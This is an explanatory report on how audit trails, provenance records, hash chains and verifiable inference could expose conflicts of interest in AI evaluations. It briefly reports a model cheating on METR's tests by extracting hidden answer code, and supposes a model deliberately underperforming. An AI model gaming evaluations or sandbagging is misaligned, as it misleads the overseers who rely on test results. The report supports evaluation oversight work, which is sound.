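# Audit Trails and Provenance Records for AI Evaluation Decisions: What They Can and Cannot Show

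## What is an evaluation decision, and how can a stake distort it?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Companies that build the most capable models (frontier models) run these tests before release. Governments and outside organisations run their own, and the results help determine whether a model goes on sale. An *evaluation decision* is any choice that shapes an evaluation or its use, such as picking the test, leaving out a run, setting the pass mark or approving the release. The *assessor* is the person, organisation or AI system that makes the choice. The *developer* is the company that built the model being evaluated.

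Assessors often have a *stake* in the result, something they could gain or lose from it, such as pay, shares, a job offer or future access to the developer's models. An *audit trail* is a record, in time order, from which a reviewer can reconstruct who did what. Financial auditors and clinical researchers already keep such records. In an audit trail for AI evaluation, assessors would record each decision, who made it and when, and that person's stake in the outcome, so that outsiders could see which decisions were made by people who stood to gain or lose from them.

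### One evaluation, from test to release

Suppose a developer asks an outside assessor whether a new model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The assessor first chooses ten simulated networks as the test. The easier the networks, the more dangerous the model will look. If the networks are public, their solutions may have been in the model's training data.

Evaluators next decide how much effort to put into drawing the ability out, which they call elicitation. Results depend heavily on the "harness", the software that gives the model tools, memory and chances to retry, and on the budget of tokens, the units of text the model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance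 by up to 59%, without levelling off. Testing time is also limited. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A low score after a short test can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators didn't have long enough to find it.

The assessor then runs the model ten times on each network, a hundred runs in all. Twenty runs crash. The model breaks in on 22 of the other eighty, but in four of those it found a password file that the test's builders had left by mistake. Under the developer's policy, a model passes if it succeeds in fewer than 20% of runs. The assessor must still decide how to count the crashes and the four runs with the password file, and there are two reasonable answers in each case. A crash may be the fault of the test equipment, in which case the run is uninformative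 and should be excluded, or it may be the sort of mishap that real attackers also suffer, in which case it is a failed attack. The password file may be a flaw in the test, or it may be just the kind of mistake that real attackers hope to find.

| | Stray password counts as success | Stray password counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed runs left out | 22 of 80 = 27.5% (fail) | 18 of 80 = 22.5% (fail) |
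| Crashed runs counted as failed attacks | 22 of 100 = 22% (fail) | 18 of 100 = 18% (pass) |

The model passes only if the assessor makes both choices, and neither choice falsifies anything. The 18% figure is credible if the assessor fixed both rules before the first run, but much less so if the assessor settled on them after seeing 27.5%. A reader can't tell from the figure which happened. With a hundred independent runs, sampling error alone is about eight percentage points in either direction, so a careful person could pass or fail the model.

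Two decisions remain. Somebody words the report, and "we found no evidence that the model exceeds the threshold" reads very differently from "the model broke in 18 times on a limited budget". Then the developer's managers approve the release, ask for more safeguards, or order another test.

Real evaluations depend on the same choices. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure (its usual rule), 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures but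 did not trust any of them. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. According to OpenAI, cheating had a smaller effect on METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.4, which fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified the successes won by cheating.

OpenAI sensibly concludes from such cases that a report should state the claim being tested, the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. Its list omits who made each choice and what that person stood to gain.

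### A conflict of interest is a situation

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For an assessor, the primary interest is an accurate result. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition and favours to friends or family, and most of them are legitimate in the right context.

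Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so saying that an assessor has one describes their position and does not accuse them of bias. The committee chose this definition for practical reasons. Outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, especially when the work consists of many small judgements, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Assessors may not know their own motives either. The committee cited research suggesting that small gifts can sway decisions and that people can be influenced without noticing.

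The committee argued that we should consider professionals' finances as well as their work, because most people affected by a professional decision cannot judge it, experts may be able to judge it only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls. The case for judging only the work is somewhat stronger in AI evaluation, because the runs leave files behind and a second team with those files could recompute the table above in an afternoon. But confidentiality agreements often prevent anyone except the developer and the first assessor from seeing them.

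An assessor who has promised confidentiality and then discovers a danger to the public has two conflicting duties. The committee called this a conflict of obligation. It can be mistaken for a conflict of interest, but declaring shareholdings does not resolve it.

METR's policy has a workable test for when a conflict of interest is serious (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). Staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read that account would trust the assessment materially less.

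### Kinds of stake

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) includes a fable about a man, Andy, who has most of the kinds of stake. Andy founds an AI company with his sister, and they pitch their father for investment. He later gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating his sister's company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. He worries that he would lose the job and any future invitation to evaluate if he wrote a critical report, and decides to write a favourable one.

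The equity is a financial stake, the easiest kind to see. Conflict of interest policies concentrate on money, and the National Academies committee thought this reasonable because money is easier to count and to regulate fairly than other interests, not because it corrupts more. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment or free model use, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the reward for a particular finding, but an assessor who relies on such fees still has an interest in getting the next contract.

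The job offer is a career stake, and such stakes are hard to avoid in a field this small. METR's founder, Barnes, has written that the organisation needs people who might otherwise work at frontier labs and competes directly with the labs to hire them. The companies whose models METR's staff examine are therefore also the staff's most likely other employers.

Andy's worry about invitations is a stake in access. This stake can exist even if no money changes hands, because an evaluator can't work without access to the model, and the developer controls that access. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed a pilot under way at the company. Nothing in the article suggests that OpenAI was punishing a bad finding, but an assessor whose access shrinks still learns that the developer decides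 how much it gets.

Andy's sister and father give him personal stakes, and friendships can create them too. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent. Placing assessors inside a company may strengthen such ties. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors with a desk and a badge end up at the Friday drinks with people they then find hard to criticise.

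A stake can also be ideological. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk. An ideological stake can bias an evaluator in the opposite direction from a commercial one. Someone who has spent ten years warning about dangerous AI may be too quick to find it. This kind of stake is also the hardest to separate from the job, because concern about the danger is often why people become evaluators.

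Organisations can have stakes, just as people can. An employee with no AI shares or job offers could honestly submit a blank declaration of interests, even if their employer's largest donor had a fortune in AI stock. Bak-Coleman's main complaint about the field is that wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. His argument is about structure and public trust. He does not show that any donor changed a finding, and he says his point does not depend on anyone's intentions.

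### Who tests frontier models, and who pays

Developers' own teams know the systems best, but they also depend on them most, because the developer pays them, commonly partly in shares. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration gathered opinions for its *Independent Evaluations* (2024). It found internal evaluation more mature than independent evaluation, but also quoted the objection that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". The usual reason for bringing in third parties is to avoid that conflict, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason too. However, its definition requires only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would admit another department of the same company.

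Among the non-profits, METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies it assesses. Epoch AI, a research group behind the FrontierMath benchmark, lists each of the larger gifts it receives. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work.

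Commercial firms also do evaluations. Goodfire sells tools for examining how models work internally. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the approach down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's current work at OpenAI looked much like contracting.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Besides evaluating AI systems itself, the UK institute helps fund METR and has contracted Apollo Research to build tests for deception.

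The newest arrangement is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a developer, in principle with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic's chief executive proposed it in September 2026, and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asked that no such evaluator be owned by a frontier company or accept payment that depends on its findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded evaluators. Their terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site without payment, with OpenAI covering computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and may screen them for conflicts of interest,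 so the company with the largest stake in the result helps decide which conflicts disqualify an evaluator. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access fell well short of an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Four documents that are easy to confuse

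Suppose that in the invented evaluation the lead assessor had a job offer from the developer. Where would an outsider find out what happened?

A *technical run log* is the file in which the testing software records prompts, model outputs, commands, errors, times and scores as it runs. It will contain the twenty crashes and the four stray passwords, but not the reason for counting them one way or the other, and it may not include the name of the person who decided.

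That belongs in a *provenance record*, a structured statement of the inputs, actions and agents that produced a result. Here it would show that the 18% came from these hundred runs under these two rules, and that the lead assessor adopted both rules three hours after the first totals came in. Engineers can make later changes to such a record detectable.

The job offer would appear in neither. It belongs in a *declaration of interests*, where the assessor states their own stakes. A declaration describes a person, so it doesn't show which decisions that person made unless somebody links it to the provenance record.

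The *published report* is the account the public gets. Its authors choose what to include and how to word it, sometimes after the developer has read it. METR chose to disclose, in an unusually frank note at the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR understood the review to concern only confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

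This report tests the claim that joining the run log, the provenance record and the declaration of interests would expose conflicts that none of them reveals alone. In the example, a reviewer could match the records by name and time and see that someone with a job offer from the developer chose both of the rules that turned a fail into a pass, when the failing figure was already on the screen. A conflict of interest is a situation, so the reviewer can establish it without knowing what anyone was thinking. This doesn't establish whether the offer influenced the decision, since an assessor with no offer might have picked the same rules for the same reasons. The method would also miss the conflict if the lead assessor settled the rules in an unrecorded conversation or did not declare the offer.

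## How is a provenance record of an evaluation decision built?

Someone has to break a decision into standard parts before software can store or search it. The most general scheme for this is *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical rules for the web. It applies to any subject, from newspaper articles to laboratory data.

### The W3C model

The PROV scheme has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a set of rules. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or running software.

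Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity "used" an entity. An entity "was generated by" an activity, "was derived from" another entity or "was attributed to" an agent. An activity "was associated with" an agent, and one agent "acted on behalf of" another.

In the invented evaluation, the lead assessor chose the scoring rules after seeing the first totals. If the lead assessor has the staff code P-07, the decision looks like this in PROV's notation, where "ex:" marks names made up for the example:

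```
entity(ex:first-totals)
entity(ex:scoring-rules)
activity(ex:choose-rules, 2026-11-03T11:40:00, 2026-11-03T12:00:00)
agent(ex:P-07, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])
agent(ex:assessor-org, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])

used(ex:choose-rules, ex:first-totals, 2026-11-03T11:40:00)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:scoring-rules, ex:choose-rules, 2026-11-03T12:00:00)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:choose-rules, ex:P-07, -)
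wasAttributedTo(ex:scoring-rules, ex:P-07)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:P-07, ex:assessor-org, ex:choose-rules)
```

The line beginning "used" matters most because it shows that P-07 had the totals before the rules existed. If P-07 had fixed the rules before the runs, the record would not contain that line.

PROV distinguishes use from influence. For example, a painter may mix some paint but never put it on the canvas, and W3C would not normally say the painting was derived from that paint. To state that the totals shaped the rules, the record's author would have to add a "was derived from" line, and PROV sets no test for when that line is justified. The record can therefore show what P-07 had seen, but not whether it influenced the choice.

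The dash in the "was associated with" line marks an empty slot for a *plan*, the steps the agent intended to follow. An assessor who wrote a scoring protocol in advance would name it there, and a reviewer could compare the protocol with what happened.

The last line links the person to the employer. In PROV, an agent that delegates work keeps some responsibility for it. W3C gives the example of a student who publishes a web page for a university department. Which student did it may matter less than that the department asked for it. This link is useful for evaluation because an employer can have a stake that its staff do not, as the case of the blank declaration showed.

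PROV has no type or relation for ownership, funding or any other stake. Users may add their own attributes, so an engineer could attach "job offer from the developer" to P-07, but the label alone would not show when the offer was open. A better method is to record each declaration of interests as a dated entity attributed to the person who made it.

PROV can also record who wrote a provenance record and when, because a *bundle*, which is a named set of PROV statements, can have its own author and date. W3C, for example, described one of its own drafts in two bundles, one from the authors' point of view and one from that of its publication process. A developer and an outside assessor could likewise each publish a bundle about the same evaluation, and readers could see where the two accounts differ. Teams can generate the notation with prov, a Python library that has functions for creating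 agents, attributions and delegations.

### A logging system for language models

PROV supplies a vocabulary, but a working system must also record events as they happen and protect the records from later editing. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a system designed to do both. It is meant for cases such as a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank wants to know which version of the chatbot was running and who approved it, but the evidence is scattered across emails, configuration files and several tracking tools.

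The design has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing tools write an entry for each technical event, such as the end of a training run, a completed evaluation or a deployment. Human decisions leave no such trace, so people log them manually as one of three kinds of event. An *approval* authorises something, such as the release of a model. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from the normal controls for a limited time or purpose. An *attestation* is a statement that something is true, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each of these entries names the person who owns the decision and gives their reasons, what the decision covers, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

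P-07's choice of scoring rules does not fit any of the three event types well. It does not authorise anything, and if the protocol left the choice open, it does not depart from a control either. The design covers the final approval of an evaluation better than the many small choices that produced the number, so an evaluation team would need to add an event type for those choices.

The store layer keeps the entries in order in a log that accepts additions but no changes. Companies that will not share their logs can publish a signed pointer to an entry and a few harmless fields, so that an outsider can check the entry's integrity without reading the confidential material. In the use layer, auditors verify the log, filter it by model or date, and export what they need. The system can also log these exports to record who looked at what.

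Every entry shares the same core fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| event_id, timestamp, event_type | Which event, when, and of what kind |
| system, actor | The software involved, and who or what acted |
| model_id, dataset_id, deployment_id | What the event concerned |
| details | Anything else, in free form |
| prev_hash, curr_hash | Fingerprints of the previous entry and of this one |
| sig (optional) | A digital signature |

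The actor field names whoever made the decision, but there is no field for what that person stood to gain. An assessor could mention a stake under "details", but different people would word it differently and many would leave it out. Ojewale and colleagues allow for "profiles", sets of extra requirements for a particular sector, and suggest one that requires approval before any deployment. A profile for evaluators would be a better place to record interests, because it could require every decision to cite a current declaration of them.

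Ojewale and colleagues also built a prototype, an open-source Python library. A developer adds one short instruction to a training script, and the library then logs training and evaluation events automatically. For human decisions, a command-line tool prompts for the owner, the reasons and the scope. Its questions are stored in a small settings file, so adding one about stakes looks like a minor change. The prototype shows that such a log is feasible. They leave to future research how auditors would use one and whether having one would change anyone's behaviour.

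### A worked log and a search for stakes

Here is a log of the invented evaluation, cut down to four entries. P-12 is a second assessor, and P-31 is a manager at the developer.

| Entry | Time | Actor | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 Nov, 10:00 | P-12 | Test chosen | Ten simulated networks, ten runs on each |
| 2 | 3 Nov, 09:00 | Test software | Runs completed | 20 crashes; 22 break-ins in the other 80 runs (27.5%) |
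| 3 | 3 Nov, 12:00 | P-07 | Scoring rules chosen | Crashes and stray-password runs count as failures (18%) |
| 4 | 4 Nov, 16:00 | P-31 | Approval | Below the 20% limit; release |

The stakes sit in a separate table, a dated register of interests:

| Person | Stake in the developer | Held from | Held until | Declared on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-07 | Job offer | 28 Oct 2026 | (still open) | 30 Oct 2026 |
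| P-12 | Consulting contract | 1 Feb 2026 | 30 Jun 2026 | 1 Feb 2026 |
| P-31 | Salary and shares | 5 May 2024 | (still held) | 5 May 2024 |

A short database query joins the two. It matches each log entry to the register by the actor's code, and keeps the entry if its date falls within the period when that person held a stake in the developer:

```sql
SELECT decisions.entry, decisions.actor, decisions.event, register.stake
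FROM   decisions
JOIN   register ON register.person = decisions.actor
WHERE  register.company = 'the developer'
  AND  decisions.decided_on >= register.held_from
  AND  (register.held_until IS NULL
        OR decisions.decided_on <= register.held_until);
```

The query returns entries 3 and 4. Entry 4 is expected, because a developer's managers normally approve its releases, and a real log would produce many such matches. Entry 3 is the one to investigate, because the developer had hired the assessors to be independent.

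The query does not return entry 1, because P-12's contract ended four months before P-12 chose the networks. Whether a stake should count for some time after it ends is a policy question. If the policy is to look back a year, adding one term to the query will return entry 1 as well.

The register has separate columns for when a stake began and when the person declared it, because the same query can give different answers on different days. If P-07 had waited until 20 November to declare the job offer, a reviewer who ran the query on the day of the release would have found only entry 4. A later reviewer can use the two dates to distinguish a conflict the organisation knew about and accepted from one it learned of too late.

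The query as written finds only personal stakes. If the log also records whom each person acted for, as PROV's "acted on behalf of" relation does, and the register lists organisations as well as people, the query can match on either the person or the organisation. It would then return a decision by someone who had no personal stake but whose employer had a large one.

### What a hash chain protects

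Someone with access to the log could hide the conflict in entry 3 just by replacing "P-07" with "P-12". The query would then return only the manager's approval. The usual defence starts with a *hash function*, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a common hash function that produces 256-bit fingerprints. Changing a single character of the text changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

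In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the entry and also the fingerprint before it. Writing E for an entry, F for its fingerprint, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two texts end to end:

Fₙ = H(Eₙ ‖ Fₙ₋₁)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the prototype uses the fixed word "GENESIS" as F₀. A reviewer recomputes every fingerprint from the start and compares the results with the stored ones. After the change to entry 3, the comparison comes out as follows, with G for a fingerprint that differs from the stored one:

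| Entry | Stored | Recomputed | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F₁ | F₁ | Yes |
| 2 | F₂ | F₂ | Yes |
| 3 (actor changed to P-12) | F₃ | G₃ | No |
| 4 | F₄ | G₄ | No |

Entry 4 fails although nobody touched it, because its fingerprint depends on that of entry 3. The check would catch a careless forger, or one who can edit entries but not fingerprints. But the formula contains no secret, so the log's owner can overwrite F₃ with G₃ and F₄ with G₄, and the altered log will pass every check. An ordinary laptop can recompute the fingerprints of even a million short entries in seconds.

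The owner could also rebuild the chain from "GENESIS" with a different history, in which P-12 chose the scoring rules on 1 November, before any run had started. The new chain would be internally consistent, and the 18% would appear to come from a plan made in advance.

Removing the end of the log is easier still, because no fingerprint needs recomputing. If the owner deletes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain will reveal whether anyone has truncated the log, but this is true only if the reviewer knows from another source how long the log should be. Replaying the chain reveals an entry missing from the middle even without that knowledge.

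Checking a hash chain therefore proves only that the entries match the final fingerprint. If the reviewer got both the log and the fingerprint from the log's owner, the check provides very little evidence about whether the owner tampered with the entries.

### Signatures, timestamps and outside copies

To add a *digital signature*, the signer uses a secret private key to sign the entry together with the previous fingerprint. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. The signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this text at this place in the chain. If P-07 signed entry 3 with a key that only P-07 held, the developer could not put P-12's name on it, and P-07 could not plausibly deny having made the choice. But if the log's owner holds everyone's private keys, as an employer's IT department might, the owner can rebuild the chain and re-sign it. Signatures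 also do not prevent anyone from deleting entries from the end of the chain.

A signature does not make a statement true either. In *FlashProve-Next*, a paper on proving which model produced an answer, Song (2026) dismisses signed receipts from AI companies because each is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

The time in a log entry normally comes from the computer's clock, which its owner can set. To get a *trusted timestamp*, the assessor sends a document's fingerprint to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. This proves that the document existed by then. A timestamp from 2 November on the scoring rules would prove that the rules existed before the runs.

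The timestamp would not prove that these were the only rules written. Only one of the example's four combinations of rules gives a pass, so a dishonest assessor could timestamp all four on 2 November, wait for the results, and present only the one that passes. To prevent this, the assessor has to put every version of the rules into a single log and let an outsider hold that log's fingerprint.

An outside copy of a log's latest fingerprint is called an *external anchor*. The holder might be a regulator, a rival evaluator or a newspaper that prints the fingerprint. Suppose a regulator received F₄ on the evening of 4 November. The owner can still rebuild the chain or cut off entry 4, but the regulator will notice that the chain no longer contains F₄. The anchor proves that the entries up to F₄ are unchanged since the regulator received it. It does not protect later entries or correct a log that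 was false or incomplete from the start.

The timing of the anchor also matters. Many systems would anchor the log once a day, at midnight. In the example, the totals arrived at 09:00 and P-07 chose the rules at 12:00 the same day, which leaves the owner twelve hours to change the log to show that the rules came first. The midnight anchor would then certify the false order. An assessor who wants to prove that the rules came first should anchor the log after writing them and before starting the first run.

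A regulator that holds only F₄ needs the whole chain to check one entry, which is a problem because an evaluation log may be long and mostly confidential. A *Merkle tree* solves this by hashing entries in pairs. With four entries, the operator hashes the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 together, does the same for 3 and 4, and then hashes the two results to get a single "root", which it publishes. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator hands over entry 3, the fingerprint of entry 4 and the combined fingerprint of entries 1 and 2. The reviewer hashes these in the right order and checks that the result matches the root.

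Proving that an entry is in a log of four takes two extra fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A reviewer can therefore check that an entry is in a log of 1,048,576 with 20 extra fingerprints, or 640 bytes, without seeing the other entries.

A fingerprint can still reveal an entry whose text is easy to guess. An outsider who suspects that an entry reads "P-31, approval, 4 November, 16:00" can hash that text and check whether the result matches the fingerprint. The standard remedy is to add a random string to each entry before hashing it, as Song does.

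A *transparency log* is a public Merkle tree that its operator may only add to. Web browsers have relied on such logs since the 2010s to catch fraudulent website certificates. The operator can prove that an entry is present and that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so nobody can remove an entry or cut off the end of the log without being detected. An operator could still keep two trees and show different ones to different people, but outside witnesses can expose this by comparing the roots they have received.

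### Tools that evaluators could use now

Software engineers already sign records of this kind to prove that the program a customer downloads is the one the developers built. With in-toto, an open-source framework, each person or machine signs a statement about the step it carried out, including fingerprints of the step's inputs and outputs. The project's owner signs a "layout" that lists the steps and the keys allowed to sign each one. An evaluation team could write a layout that requires one person's key for the scoring rules and another's for the final result. If P-07 tried to sign both, verification would fail.

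Sigstore, a related project, makes signing easier for people who would otherwise lose or share their keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address, and gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. Sigstore then enters the signature in a public transparency log. This ties the decision to a named account, which the stake query needs. But the log shows the account name, so an assessor working on a confidential evaluation might prefer a private version.

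The nearest thing to a common format for evaluations themselves is the log produced by Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. It contains the task, the model's name, the settings and code version, the messages and tool calls in each attempt, and the scores. If someone changes a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value and adds the author, the time and a reason. This edit record comes close to a provenance record for decisions like P-07's, but it has no field for the author's stake. The log is also an ordinary file that its owner can rewrite, unless the team adds signatures or anchors.

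### Proving which model produced the outputs

An evaluation log identifies the model by name, but a company can serve a compressed version, change the hidden instructions or route some requests to a cheaper model under the same name. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case that the developer disclosed. In June 2026, the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Fable stated that the service would silently degrade the model's behaviour if a classifier detected someone using the model to develop frontier language models. An outside assessor testing the model's skill at AI research might have triggered the classifier and measured the degraded version, and the log would still have identified the model as Claude Fable.

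Auditors also need to know whether the model on sale is the one that was evaluated. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report on the website of the safety research group FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful, partly because developers want to detect insiders who tamper with their models.

The method that takes the least computation is to run the model again. Song reviews several techniques for this, including TOPLOC and DiFR. TOPLOC stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of output, which a checker compares with the results of a single pass through a reference copy of the model. DiFR fixes the random seed in advance and can distinguish a model from its heavily compressed version almost without error. But the checker needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions.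 An ordinary customer will not get these, though a government institute or an embedded evaluator might.

If the checker cannot have the weights, special hardware can provide evidence of what was run. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software loaded there. In 2025, researchers at Cambridge proposed *attestable audits*, in which the developer's weights and the assessor's test questions meet only inside such an area, so neither side sees the other's material. The chip's signature ties the score to one model, one test and one version of the code. The slowdown is modest. Song cites figures for Nvidia's H100 chip showing that protected hardware processes 2.9% less when it serves 64 requests at once and 15.4% less when it serves one. However, everyone has to trust the chip's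 maker, and attackers may find flaws in the hardware.

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip. It shows mathematically that someone carried out a specified computation correctly, without revealing anything else about it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system built with researchers from universities including EPFL and MIT. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model, like a fingerprint of its weights, and then proves for each response that this model produced it. Anthropic suggested that such proofs could also help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

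The difficulty is the computation needed to make the proofs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that anyone can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but that a leading system for whole responses proves only 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine. The UK institute's cyber test, mentioned earlier, used budgets of up to 100 million tokens. At those rates, one machine would need between 13 months and a little over two years to prove that many. Pogorelec (2026) put FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

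FlashProve also runs on a slightly different version of the model from the one a company serves. According to Song, it uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial systems use faster, approximate decimals. The two versions can produce different text in long responses, and an honest company would then be unable to prove the answer it gave.

FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, leaves the company's software unchanged and checks random samples of the computation afterwards. At the default setting, it catches a company that cheats on at least half of the computation. Each check has at least an even chance of hitting a part where the company cheated, so the company has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing all 105 checks. Even if it makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of escaping at least once is about one in a trillion.

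The guarantee does not cover a company that cheats on slightly less than half. Lowering the limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples in all instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work. Even with a lighter setting of 153 samples, proving a response from a very small model took roughly 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore expects companies to prove perhaps 1% of their responses, chosen at random after they have committed to all of them.

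Evaluators could borrow this idea. Suppose the developer in the example had secretly used a weaker, safer model for ten of the hundred runs. If it had to commit to all hundred before an outsider picked twenty at random for proof, the chance of including at least one of the ten would be about 90%. The proofs would concern only the runs, so they would be just as valid for a model that deliberately underperformed, and they would have no bearing on P-07's choice of rules.

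## What must evaluators now record about themselves?

The stake query in the worked log found P-07 only because P-07 had declared the job offer. Someone has to decide which ties assessors must declare and how far back they must look. For outside assessors of frontier models, the main attempt to set such rules so far is AEF-1, a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote for their own field.

### AEF-1 and its checklist

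The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on December 4, 2025. The Forum has twelve member organisations and was founded by Transluce, which also chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards to which METR staff contributed. In a September 2026 letter, the Forum named three early adopters: Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Two of the three had helped to produce the standard they adopted. Many professions began by writing their own rules, but here it means that people with interests at stake chose the questions evaluators must answer about their interests.

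AEF-1 lists conditions that an evaluation should meet and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in and publish. Under §2.2, the developer (the "system provider") must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, which excludes a subsidiary or another department of the same company. The standard also opposes payment that depends on the results, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for inspecting AI companies.

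Other ties are acceptable if the evaluator discloses them. The general rule in §2.4 is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific items follow, including financial dependence. Equity falls under §2.4(3), so an evaluator must disclose any shares that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. There is also a yes-or-no question in §2.4(5) about whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

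The team in the invented evaluation could truthfully answer "No" to the employment question. P-07 had an offer from the developer but had not started work there. P-12's consulting contract had ended in June. P-31 worked for the developer as the manager who approved the release, and was not on the outside team. A reader who saw only that answer would learn nothing about the person who changed a fail to a pass.

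A "Yes" would help only a little more, because the question covers the whole team and the answer would not show who has the second job or which decisions that person made.

An evaluator also needs control over its own text. Otherwise, the developer can remove both the findings and the disclosures. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum treats "full editorial control" as part of independence, but current practice falls short of that. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit METR's draft before METR signed off on it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know about both arrangements because METR disclosed them.

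### What the checklist leaves out

The most detailed public criticism of AEF-1 is Bak-Coleman's post of December 3, 2026. He wrote its fable of Andy and his sister to test the standard, and concluded that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of Andy's conflicts.

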